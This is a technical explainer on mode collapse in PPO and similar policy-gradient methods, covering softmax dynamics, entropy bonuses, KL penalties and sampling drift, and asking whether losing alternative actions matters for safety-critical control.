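# Mode collapse in PPO and similar policy-gradient methods, and whether lost alternative actions matter for safety-critical control

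## How PPO chooses and learns actions

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number (the reward) that rates the result, and changes so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is one of the best-known algorithms for doing this. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) as a simpler substitute for trust region policy optimisation, an earlier method that also limits how far behaviour can shift in one update. PPO has been used for tasks ranging from playing the video game Dota to laying out computer chips (Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, 2020). Close relatives of PPO now train language models to reason.

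PPO often produces a controller that does one thing in each situation, even where several options would have worked equally well. The loss of the other options is usually called mode collapse. It may not matter in a video game, but in a car or an aircraft the one remaining option might be blocked, or the machine might fail to carry it out as intended. Judging this risk requires knowing exactly what the policy has lost, which depends on how PPO represents and learns actions.

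### One obstacle, two ways round

Suppose a vehicle is driving towards an obstacle in the middle of the road, with room to pass on either side. The *state* is a complete description of the situation, including the vehicle's position and speed and the obstacle's position. The *action* is what the vehicle does next, such as steering left, steering right or going straight. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. In PPO, the policy is a neural network that gives each action a probability in each state, and during training the software picks an action at random according to those probabilities. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, and the *return* is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted so that later rewards count for slightly less.

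An agent can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but it cannot take a path in between. *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (2026) notes that a path on one side cannot be deformed into a path on the other without crossing the obstacle. With three obstacles that can each be passed on either side, there are eight combinations. A *mode* of a policy is a separate peak in its probabilities over actions, so a policy that favours both left and right and avoids the middle has two modes.

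Suppose that getting past earns a return of 1 and a crash earns 0, and that the policy currently steers left 40% of the time, right 40% and straight on 20%. Its average return from this state is then 0.8. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than that average:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under the policy $\pi$, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return if the vehicle takes action $a$ first and follows the policy afterwards. Left and right each have an advantage of +0.2, and straight on has −0.8. These advantages are relative to the current policy, so once the vehicle has stopped driving into the obstacle, its average return is 1 and the advantage of both left and right is zero, though neither action has become worse.

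OpenAI's tutorial *Key Concepts in RL* adds that when several actions tie for best, all are optimal, and an optimal policy may choose among them at random or always choose the same one. An *alternative action* is any action other than the policy's first choice that would also succeed from the same state, such as right when the first choice is left.

### From network to action

PPO implementations normally use one of two output layers. When the designer can list the actions, the network produces a score for each. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 2, 2 and 1.3 for left, right and straight on give almost exactly the 40:40:20 split above. The resulting *categorical* distribution can give high probability to two very different actions at once.

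A real steering wheel turns through a continuous range of angles, and for such actions the usual choice is a *Gaussian*, the bell curve. The network outputs a mean $\mu(s)$, and the software adds random noise scaled by a spread $\sigma$:

$$a = \mu(s) + \sigma z$$

where $z$ is a draw from the standard bell curve. With a mean of 20 degrees left and a spread of 5, about two thirds of the draws fall between 15 and 25 degrees left. If the vehicle has several controls, such as steering and braking, each gets its own mean and spread and its own independent noise.

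The spread can be another output of the network or a separate learned parameter that does not depend on the state. OpenAI's teaching implementation of PPO uses a separate parameter, so the steering noise is as large beside an obstacle as on an empty road. Either way, a Gaussian has a single peak at its mean, which makes it a *unimodal policy* that cannot favour hard left and hard right at the same time.

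Hsu and colleagues use "standard PPO" to mean PPO with a categorical distribution for discrete actions, a Gaussian for continuous ones, and the clipped objective described below. These choices are more convention than requirement. They also tested PPO with a Beta distribution and found that it did better on several tasks.

### Learning from a batch

The idea behind policy-gradient methods, the family to which PPO belongs, is to make actions that turned out better than average more probable and the others less so. The basic update of Schulman and colleagues amounts to

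$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The network's weights are $\theta$. Moving them in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ makes the action $a_t$, which the vehicle took at time $t$, more probable in state $s_t$. The estimated advantage $\hat A_t$ multiplies this direction, so a positive estimate pushes the probability up and a negative one pushes it down. The formula averages these products over all $N$ recorded steps in a batch. An action that the policy did not try during the batch contributes no term of its own.

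The hat on the advantage marks it as an estimate, because the true value is unknown. PPO trains a value function, often a second network, to predict the return from each state, then compares the prediction with what happened. If the predicted value in front of the obstacle is 0.8 and the vehicle steers past it and receives a return of 1, the estimated advantage of steering is 1 − 0.8 = +0.2.

Collecting experience is slow, and the basic update uses each batch for only one step. Taking many steps on the same batch is tempting, but the data describe the policy that collected them, and they become less reliable as the weights move away from it. When Schulman and colleagues tried it without any safeguard, the policy often changed so much that performance collapsed. PPO's answer is to maximise a different quantity:

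$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \bar\rho_t \hat A_t\right)$$

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \bar\rho_t = \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)$$

The new policy uses the current weights $\theta$, and the old policy is the one that collected the batch. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the old policy's probability of it, so it equals 1 before the first step. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer endpoint. A typical $\epsilon$ is 0.2.

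In the example, the old policy steered left with probability 0.4, and the estimated advantage was +0.2. Raising the probability of steering left increases this term of the objective until the probability reaches 0.48, where the ratio is 1.2. Beyond that, the term stays flat. Going straight on had an old probability of 0.2 and a negative advantage, so lowering its probability increases its term only until the probability reaches 0.16. These limits are proportional to the old probability, so a common action's probability can change by more than a rare one's before the term goes flat.

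The minimum in the formula handles changes in the wrong direction. Changing the weights for one state can also change the policy in another, and might accidentally lower the probability of left to 0.3. The ratio is then 0.75, below the band, but the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the gradient still pushes the probability back up. Clipping therefore removes the incentive to move too far in a direction that improves the objective, without preventing the correction of mistakes.

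Hsu and colleagues point out that a single large step can carry the policy well past the clipping band, because the clip takes effect only once the ratio has left the band. For this reason, the implementation documented in OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization* also stops the update early if the new policy has drifted too far from the old one on average. The open-source library Stable-Baselines3, as documented in *PPO*, offers a similar stop but leaves it off by default.

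Each round of PPO begins by running the current policy for a fixed number of steps to collect a batch of data, often in several copies of the environment at once. The software estimates an advantage for every recorded step. It then shuffles the batch into small portions and passes over the whole batch several times, changing the weights after each portion. It then discards the data and collects a new batch with the new policy. With the default settings of Stable-Baselines3 and one copy of the environment, a batch holds 2,048 steps, a portion holds 64, and there are ten passes, so the weights change 320 times before the policy acts again. For Atari video games, Schulman and colleagues used settings that give only 12 changes per batch.

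Clipping made a large difference on the seven simulated robotics tasks in "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms". Scores were scaled so that 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result on each task. PPO averaged 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 without clipping, though the second average is negative only because of a very low score on one task.

PPO's objective can also include an *entropy bonus*. The entropy of a policy in one state measures how spread out its probabilities are. For listed actions Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard definition, which amounts to

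$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

An even split between left and right has an entropy of 0.69 (with natural logarithms), a 99:1 split has 0.06, and always choosing the same side has zero. The entropy bonus adds a small multiple of the entropy to the objective, mainly to keep the policy exploring. It rewards spread of any kind, so giving some probability to driving into the obstacle raises entropy as much as giving the same probability to passing it on the right.

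Many PPO policies are trained without an entropy bonus. Schulman and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.01 on Atari but left it out of the robotics comparison, and its default weight in Stable-Baselines3 is zero.

### What "mode collapse" can mean

A PPO policy typically becomes less random during training, as OpenAI notes. Learning should cause some of this decrease, so a definition of mode collapse has to exclude that part.

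The term "mode collapse" comes from generative adversarial networks, programs that learn to imitate a set of examples, such as photographs, but sometimes produce only a few of the kinds in the set. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) describes a similar problem in policies, where several courses of action earn equal or nearly equal reward but the trained policy follows only a few of them. For a single decision, mode collapse means that training removes nearly all probability from good actions other than the dominant one.

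The wording is "nearly all" because softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly zero. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) makes the same allowance and proposes a useful measure, the effective number of modes. This is the exponential of the entropy over the different ways of succeeding, calculated from successful attempts only. It is 2 if successes split evenly between left and right, and about 1.06 if they split 99:1.

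If the vehicle then learns to stop hitting the obstacle, and its probabilities move from 40:40:20 to 50:50:0, entropy drops from 1.05 to 0.69 but the effective number of modes stays at 2. The policy has improved without losing an alternative. A drop in entropy is therefore weak evidence of mode collapse unless we also know which actions became less likely.

Even with that settled, the phrase covers three situations that call for different remedies.

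A Gaussian distribution has only one peak, so a Gaussian steering policy that passes on the left never had a second peak on the right to lose. Changing the reward or training for longer will not add one, because that requires a different kind of output distribution.

*Training removes one of two peaks.* A categorical policy starts with 40% probability on each side and ends with 99% on the left, although the right is still as good as it was at the start. This is mode collapse in the strict sense, and the cause must be in the objective, the data or the update.

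*The deployed controller always takes the most probable action.* A policy might finish training with 51% on left and 49% on right. If the operator turns off random sampling, the vehicle goes left every time. It then behaves just like the 99:1 policy, but training has not removed the option of going right, and other software could still read that option from the network's output.

In *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024) describe training a stochastic policy and then deploying its deterministic version as common practice. They say that stochastic controllers are often undesirable because they lack robustness, safety and traceability. For a Gaussian policy, the deterministic version outputs the mean. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani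 and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to tasks with explicit constraints.

Many engineers remove random variation for safety, so anyone who argues that a policy with several modes is safer needs to explain how the policy could use the alternatives without choosing between them at random.

The literature also mixes claims about PPO's output layer with claims about its training. In *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a program to keep aircraft apart and compare it with PPO. They describe PPO as typically using a unimodal Gaussian, which is a property of the output layer, but later write that the policies it learns "tend to collapse", which is an effect of training. Their task has 27 discrete combinations of heading, speed and flight level. A categorical distribution over these actions can have several peaks, yet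 they report giving their PPO baseline continuous outputs for heading and speed. A larger entropy bonus would not fix a problem caused by the Gaussian, because it would only widen the single peak. A richer output layer might still collapse if the problem is training.

### One action in each state, several routes overall

A policy with one peak in every state can still produce different behaviour in different states. A vehicle that approaches an obstacle slightly left of centre may almost always pass it on the left, and one that approaches slightly right of centre may almost always pass it on the right. Someone watching many runs from varied starting points would see both routes and might wrongly conclude that the policy is likely to take either route from the same state.

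Runs can take different routes even when they start at the same place and every step uses a single Gaussian. In a constructed example from *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies* (2026), 128 such runs pass an obstacle on both sides. Early random deviations are small, but the mean action depends on position in a way that amplifies them. Without the noise, all 128 would follow the same path. Once a vehicle has drifted left, the policy may give almost no probability to going right from its new state. If the left side then turns out to be blocked, other runs' success on the right does not help that vehicle.

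## Why maximising expected reward favours one action

When training removes one of two good actions from a categorical policy, the objective is the natural first place to look for the cause. PPO and similar methods maximise expected reward, which includes no bonus for keeping a second good action.

### No credit for a second good action

For a single decision among several actions, where action $i$ has probability $p_i$ and earns reward $r_i$, the expected reward is

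$$J(p) = \sum_i p_i\, r_i$$

The expected reward $J$ is linear in the action probabilities. Moving a small amount of probability $\delta$ from action $j$ to action $i$ changes $J$ by $\delta(r_i - r_j)$, whatever the probabilities were beforehand. Suppose that passing an obstacle on the left earns 1, passing on the right earns 0.95 because the route is slightly longer, and a crash earns 0. Moving one percentage point from right to left adds 0.0005 to the expected reward, whether the probability of passing on the right is 50% or 2%. The policy can therefore keep improving until that probability reaches zero.

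If both sides give a reward of 1, the expected reward is 1 whether the policy splits probability between them 50:50, 99:1 or 100:0. At least one optimal policy is therefore always deterministic, and when actions tie, infinitely many other policies are also optimal. The same is true of tasks with many steps, because the best achievable value of each action does not depend on how the policy breaks ties later.

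Papers on language models describe both cases. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) wrote in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that naive reward maximisation "unavoidably leads to distribution collapse". This is true of the optimum when the reward has a single best output. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) considers a reward of 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one, where many outputs tie. Every policy that gives only valid answers then has the same expected reward, whether it always gives the same answer or gives them all.

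Maximising expected reward therefore means collapsing onto the better action whenever the rewards differ, however slightly. If the actions tie exactly, any mixture of them gives the same expected reward. Exact ties are probably rare in control, since a reward that counts travel time or fuel will usually differ slightly between going left and going right. When there is a tie, the policy that training reaches depends on the sequence of updates.

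### How the scores move during training

A softmax policy has a score $z_i$ for each action, and the simplest case to analyse gives each action its own freely adjustable score. Changing $z_i$ raises $p_i$ and lowers every other probability:

$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial z_i} = p_k\left(\mathbf{1}\{k=i\} - p_i\right)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{k=i\}$ is 1 when $k$ and $i$ are the same action and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by $r_k$ and adding over all actions gives the slope of expected reward:

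$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r) = p_i A_i$$

Here $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward and $A_i$ is the advantage of action $i$. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) use the same formula in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. The factor $p_i$ appears because the policy tries action $i$ in a fraction $p_i$ of its attempts, so a common action contributes to the update more often.

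Sinha and colleagues study the limit of exact gradients and infinitely small steps, called gradient flow, in which each score changes at the rate $p_i A_i$. The logarithm of the ratio of two softmax probabilities is simply the difference between their scores. Its rate of change is therefore

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i A_i - p_j A_j$$

A policy that goes left 45% of the time, right 35% and straight 20%, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, has an average reward of 0.8. Left and right therefore both have an advantage of +0.2. The score for left rises at a rate of 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09, and the score for right at 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.07. Left becomes more likely relative to right, although both earn the same reward, because the policy already chooses left more often.

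Sinha and colleagues infer a feedback loop from this law. The more probable of two good outcomes gets the larger update, which makes it more probable still, until it has all the probability. They call this collapse inevitable under expected-reward maximisation and say it does not depend on exploration or unequal rewards.

### Inverse probability scaling and the grid test

Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, which cancels the factor $p_i$ in the update. They built it into Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that compares each attempt with a group of attempts from the same starting point instead of using a learned value function.

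Suppose a group contains eight successful attempts, six on the left and two on the right. Ordinary GRPO gives all eight the same reward, so none is above average and nothing changes. With scaling, each attempt on the left gets a reward of 1/0.75 = 1.33 and each attempt on the right gets 1/0.25 = 4. The group average is 2, so the update raises the probability of right and lowers that of left. If all eight had gone left, their scaled rewards would also be equal, and the update would not raise the probability of right.

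Sinha and colleagues' main controlled test uses a grid. The agent starts each episode in one corner, and each action either moves it one step along one axis or stops it. The reward depends only on where it stops. Rewards are low over most of the grid and highest in a set of symmetric regions, four in two dimensions and sixteen in four. They compared ordinary GRPO, GRPO with inverse probability scaling, and FlowRL, an existing method meant to match a whole distribution of rewards rather than find its maximum. All three had an entropy bonus.

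In two dimensions, GRPO and FlowRL put most of their probability on one of the four regions, while the scaled version covered all four. The table gives the distance between each policy's stopping points and a target distribution proportional to reward.

| Method | Two dimensions | Four dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.028 | 0.00052 |
| FlowRL | 0.028 | 0.00052 |
| GRPO with inverse probability scaling | 0.003 | 0.00037 |

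The distances look like averages over grid cells, because a total distance for a policy stuck on one region of four would be about 1.5 or more, so only their relative sizes matter. Scaling reduced the distance by a factor of nine in two dimensions, but by only 29% in four. The choice of target also favours the scaled method, which is designed to produce exactly that distribution. Ordinary GRPO is designed to maximise reward and would miss the target even if its attempts were spread evenly across the best regions.

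In a second grid, two outcomes earn equal reward, but 35 paths lead to outcome A and only 7 to outcome B. GRPO reached both outcomes early in training, but by the end nearly 100% of its attempts reached A, despite its entropy bonus. With scaling, the two outcomes stayed at comparable frequencies. Some preference for A is expected whatever the method, since a policy that chose evenly among all 42 paths would reach A 83% of the time, so the collapse to be explained is the rise from 83% to nearly 100%.

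The method also helped outside grids. In the HypoSpace benchmark, a language model must find as many valid explanations of some data as it can. The share it found rose from 16% to 44% in causal inference and from 32% to 90% in reconstructing three-dimensional structures.

However, a distribution proportional to reward is an awkward target for a controller, because adding a constant to every reward changes it. Rewards of 1, 1 and 0 give the desired 50:50:0. Adding 1 to each reward leaves the best actions and every advantage unchanged, but the target becomes 40:40:20, so the vehicle would drive into the obstacle one time in five. The convergence result also assumes that no reward is negative, which excludes the usual practice of penalising crashes. Sinha and colleagues note that the method does not directly apply to PPO with a learned value function, the standard version in control.

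### Is collapse inevitable?

The experiments show that GRPO can collapse, but they don't show whether the law above makes collapse inevitable. We can check that by working through a few cases.

If every action has the same reward, the average equals that reward, so every advantage $A_i$ and every product $p_i A_i$ is zero, and the action probabilities don't change. Sinha and colleagues' own equation therefore gives no update in this case, although they write that the slightly more likely outcome still receives a larger update.

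A tie between two good actions and one bad one is closer to the driving example. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the average reward is $1 - p_3$, so both good actions have an advantage of $p_3$, the probability of crashing. The law becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_1}{p_2} = p_3\,(p_1 - p_2)$$

An exactly equal split between left and right stays equal. If the policy starts out even slightly more likely to choose left, that lead grows, but only while the vehicle still sometimes crashes, because only then is a successful action better than average.

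How quickly the crashes disappear therefore decides how far the imbalance can go. The same equations give

$$\frac{dp_3}{dt} = -p_3^2\left[(1-p_3)^2 + p_1^2 + p_2^2\right]$$

Late in training, the bracketed term is between 1.5, when left and right are equally likely, and 2, when one of them has all the probability. The chance of a crash therefore shrinks at a rate roughly proportional to its own square. This means it falls roughly as $1/t$, halving each time the training time doubles. This agrees with Mei and colleagues, who proved that the shortfall from the best possible reward falls as $1/t$ for softmax policies with exact gradients, and that this rate can be improved only by a constant factor.

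Putting the $1/t$ decline into the equation for the ratio shows that, once left is well ahead, the ratio of left to right grows only as the square root of $t$. One unit of time is how long a score would take to change by $p_i A_i$ at its current rate. From the starting point of 45:35:20, the equations give the following course.

| Time | Left to right, among successes | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
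| 0 | 56:44 | 20% |
| 66 | 67:33 | 1% |
| 4,500 | 90:10 | 0.01% |
| 607,000 | 99:1 | less than 0.0001% |

At the step size of 0.4 that Mei and colleagues analyse, one unit is two and a half updates, so the last row takes about 1.5 million exact updates. When the policy's crash rate has fallen to 1%, its effective number of modes is still 1.9 out of 2, so an engineer who stopped training there would hardly notice any collapse.

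So the feedback loop is real, and exact training would eventually give one of the tied actions nearly all the probability. Sinha and colleagues describe this happening exponentially fast, but that does not follow. Their argument holds only if the gap between the two update signals persists or widens. But as the leading action takes over, the policy's average reward approaches that action's reward, so the action's advantage shrinks towards zero.

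Under this law, collapse is not exponential even when the actions' rewards differ. With only two actions, earning 1 and 0.95, the logarithm of their probability ratio changes at the rate $2p_1p_2 \times 0.05$. That rate falls as the worse action becomes rare, so the ratio eventually grows in proportion to time. Starting from an even split, it reaches 99:1 after about 1,080 units of time. This is slower than exponential collapse, but more than 500 times faster than the tie in the table, so a 5% difference in reward has a much larger effect than a head start between equally rewarded actions.

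### A different gradient keeps the ratio

The abstract of Sinha and colleagues states another law, in which the log-ratio changes in proportion to the difference in reward. That is not what their theorem says about ordinary gradient flow. It is, however, the correct law for the *natural policy gradient*, which rescales each step according to how much it changes the policy's probabilities rather than how much it changes the raw scores. When every action has its own score, the rescaling removes the factor $p_i$, and each score simply rises at the rate of its advantage:

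$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = A_i - A_j = r_i - r_j$$

Equally good actions now keep their ratio exactly. A policy that starts at 45:35:20 with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, where the third action causes a crash, ends at about 56:44:0. It maximises expected reward without collapsing onto one action. The objective has not changed, so maximising expected reward does not by itself make the loss of a tied action inevitable.

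Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021), in *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, proved a version of this for an algorithm that has to estimate action values from experience. An actor-critic method trains a policy together with a value estimate, as PPO does. In theirs, each update adds a multiple of the estimated action values to the scores, and there is no entropy bonus or other device to encourage exploration. All the scores start at zero, so the policy is initially even. They show that with high probability it becomes nearly optimal and never moves more than a fixed distance from the optimal policy that divides its choices evenly among all the best actions. With $k$ actions and a discount factor $\gamma$, the limit on that distance is

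$$\ln k + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The distance is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average difference between the logarithms of two sets of probabilities. It becomes infinite if training drives a tied action's probability to zero, so a finite limit rules out complete loss. But the limit is loose. For a single decision with three actions, two of them tied, it would still permit a split of 99.6 to 0.4 between the tied actions. The proof also assumes that rewards and transitions are linear functions of the features that describe each state, and guaranteeing an error of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^{16}$ samples. The result is therefore more useful as evidence that training can preserve tied actions than as a method for training a controller.

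The natural gradient preserves exact ties but eliminates near-ties more quickly. With a reward gap of 0.05, the ratio between the two actions' probabilities grows exponentially, as $e^{0.05t}$, and goes from even to 99:1 in about 92 units of time. This number is not directly comparable with the 1,080 above because the two methods use different time scales.

PPO follows neither law exactly. Its first step on each batch uses the ordinary gradient, but PPO estimates that gradient from a limited number of samples and adjusts the shared weights of a network rather than a separate score for each action.

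### What an entropy bonus changes

Sinha and colleagues say that their law holds regardless of entropy bonuses, "as long as the objective remains expected return". The proviso matters, because an entropy bonus changes the objective. With a bonus of weight $\tau$, the policy maximises

$$\sum_i p_i r_i - \tau\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

The second term is curved, so it has the diminishing returns that expected reward lacks. As an action becomes rare, a little extra probability for it adds more and more entropy. At the optimum, moving probability from one action to another can no longer help, which requires $r_i - \tau\log p_i$ to be the same for every action. Solving for the probabilities gives

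$$p_i = \frac{\exp(r_i/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(r_k/\tau)}$$

Under this formula, tied actions get equal probability however small $\tau$ is. When actions are close but not equal in value, their probabilities depend heavily on $\tau$. The next table shows this for the earlier rewards of 1, 0.95 and 0.

| Weight $\tau$ | Left | Right | Straight on | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.3% | 0.7% | about 0% | 0.9997 |
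| 0.1 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0.003% | 0.981 |
| 1 | 43.1% | 41.0% | 15.9% | 0.821 |

At a weight of 0.01, which Schulman and colleagues used for PPO on Atari games, the optimal policy has in practice collapsed, although right is only 5% worse than left. Weights of 0.1 and 1 keep both actions, but at 1 the vehicle drives into the obstacle about one time in six. Only the weight's size relative to the rewards matters, so multiplying all the rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing $\tau$ by ten, and no single weight is safe for every task.

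The lost reward in the last column is a bias that longer training will not remove, because the policy is already optimal for its training objective. *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs* (2024) derives an upper bound on this loss for a single decision and finds that the loss is largest when all the inferior actions have equal rewards.

Mei and colleagues proved that with exact gradients and an entropy bonus, the policy approaches the optimum exponentially fast, compared with the $1/t$ rate without the bonus. The constants can be very unfavourable, though. The bonus changes an action's score at the rate $-\tau p_i(\log p_i + H)$, where $H$ is the policy's entropy, so a rare action's score again changes slowly. This makes losing an action much easier to prevent than to reverse. If right is tied with left but has fallen to a probability of 1 in 10,000,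 a bonus of weight 0.01 needs nearly 30,000 units of time to double that probability.

These formulas use the entropy of a single decision. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning also rewards the entropy of later decisions, and its supporters make separate claims about robustness.

### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers usually start training a language model from one that already writes well, and penalise it for moving too far away. The penalty is a weight $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the new policy and the original, or reference, policy. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) combines such a penalty with an entropy bonus in PPO training and presents the pair as a way to avoid mode collapse. At the optimum, both terms keep the probability of every action that the reference policy might take above zero, but that probability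 can still be far too small to be useful.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask what the policy would look like if training solved the penalised problem perfectly. The optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(R(y)/\beta)$, where $y$ is an output, $R(y)$ its reward and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ its probability under the reference policy. The ratio between two outputs then follows from

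$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}$$

An entropy bonus is the special case in which the reference policy gives every action the same probability. This case is the most relevant to a controller trained from scratch.

If two outputs are equally likely under the reference policy, a small difference in reward makes one far more likely than the other under the optimal policy. At $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better output more than $10^{43}$ times as likely. Even perfect training would then produce a collapsed policy, so better exploration or optimisation could not prevent the collapse.

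How often this applies depends on how common such small weights are. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained language models with weights of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. At 0.05, the same reward difference gives a ratio of about 7 to 1, so the model still sometimes chooses the second option. They also show that GRPO's usual estimate of the KL penalty gives a biased gradient, so training does not exactly follow the objective the formula assumes.

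When two outputs earn the same reward, the second term is zero, so the optimal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. If the reference model makes one correct answer 15 times as likely as another, so does the optimal policy. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse, because they define a policy as having several modes only if every high-reward output has high probability. It is not collapse in the stricter sense of losing alternatives during training, because the imbalance was already in the reference model and the penalty preserved it.

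Between these cases, $\beta$ sets how much weight the optimal policy gives to the reference policy relative to the reward. In one of their examples, an output with reward 0.75 has a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference policy, and an output with reward 1 has a log-probability of −5.95. The optimal policy makes the two equally likely at $\beta = 0.25/1.9$, or about 0.13. Above that value, the lower-reward output is more likely, and below it, the higher-reward output is. Both keep a substantial share of the probability only when $\beta$ is close to 0.13.

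According to Dymetman's analysis, when rewards are only 0 or 1, shrinking $\beta$ towards zero takes the ideal optimum to the reference policy with its invalid answers removed and the remaining answers in the same proportions. This result is desirable, but it assumes that the network can represent such a policy. When it cannot, a small $\beta$ may favour a collapsed policy instead.

He illustrates this with five outputs, three of them valid. One policy keeps the three valid outputs in nearly the right proportions but gives an invalid answer 7% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on one valid output and gives an invalid answer only 2% of the time. The objective trades this five-percentage-point advantage in validity against $\beta$ times the difference in KL divergence, and with his numbers the second policy scores higher when $\beta$ is below about 0.064. Similarly, if a steering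 policy cannot keep some probability on passing either side of the obstacle without sometimes hitting it, lowering $\beta$ pushes the policy towards choosing one side.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward so that the optimal policy is diverse. Their method takes all outputs above a reward threshold, selects the one that is most probable under the reference policy, and raises the rewards of the others just enough that the optimal policy gives them all equal probability. Suppose the reference policy goes left 90% of the time and right 10%, both succeed, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Right then receives a bonus of $0.1 \times \log 9$, or 0.22, and the optimal policy is evenly split. Unlike inverse probability scaling, this method leaves the rewards of poor actions unchanged, so adding a constant to every reward does not make a crash more likely. It does need a sensible threshold for what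 counts as good.

In one test, they trained a three-billion-parameter language model to output 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format and 0 for anything else. Many runs with the modified reward produced the two numbers about equally often. With the ordinary penalty, all but one of the runs, across a range of penalty weights and random seeds, ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the original model already preferred.

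The formula for the optimum does not predict that result. Both answers earn the same reward, so a perfectly trained policy would have kept the original model's ratio between them. Random drift from finite samples is one possible explanation for why these runs lost one of the answers.

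## How sampling and clipping change the speed of collapse

With exact gradients, every action contributes to every update in proportion to its probability. PPO instead estimates the gradient from the actions its policy sampled. Suppose a batch contains 20 visits to the state in front of the obstacle, and the policy steers right 1% of the time. There is an 82% chance that the policy never steers right in those 20 visits, and then nothing in the batch shows that steering right would have worked. If steering left goes better than expected, softmax raises its probability partly by lowering the probability of steering right, even though steering right never failed.

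### Random drift between equally good actions

Chance can also remove an action that the policy tries often. Suppose a policy never crashes, goes left 60% of the time and right 40%, and gets a reward of 1 either way. If the update uses the raw reward instead of an advantage, each attempt makes the action just tried more likely. At a step size of 0.1, an attempt on the left raises the log-ratio of left to right by 0.08, and an attempt on the right lowers it by 0.12. The average change is 0.6 × 0.08 − 0.4 × 0.12 = 0, but the average entropy still drops from 0.673 to 0.672 after one attempt. This happens because moving the log-ratio away from an even split lowers entropy more than moving it back by the same amount raises it.

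*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. Sampling noise lowers the expected entropy even if the average change in the parameters is zero, provided that entropy curves downwards along every possible update. With two actions, this condition holds only until one action's probability reaches about 82%, so the theorem describes the start of the drift better than its end. Beyond that point, the policy tends to stay close to always choosing that action, because large moves back require the other action, which it rarely takes.

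The theorem implies that expected entropy falls even when every attempt receives a reward of −1. The average update is still zero, although this reward penalises common answers most often and so might seem likely to spread the policy out. Huang and colleagues observed the fall in entropy when they trained a language model this way.

Drift would also explain why GX-Chen and colleagues' language model, rewarded equally for answering 1 or 2, usually ended up giving only the answer it had preferred at the start. If the probabilities do not change on average, a policy that drifts until it gives only one answer will settle on each answer with roughly the probability it initially gave that answer. But the exact gradient's feedback loop would favour the same answer, so we cannot tell from the outcome whether drift or feedback was responsible.

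Subtracting a good baseline reduces the drift. If PPO's value function correctly predicts a return of 1, both sides have an advantage of zero and neither attempt changes the policy. Real value functions are never exact, so some noise remains. In an ablation by Huang and colleagues, methods of advantage estimation consistently slowed the loss of entropy, while the final reward on the training problems was about the same.

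### When a lucky run becomes permanent

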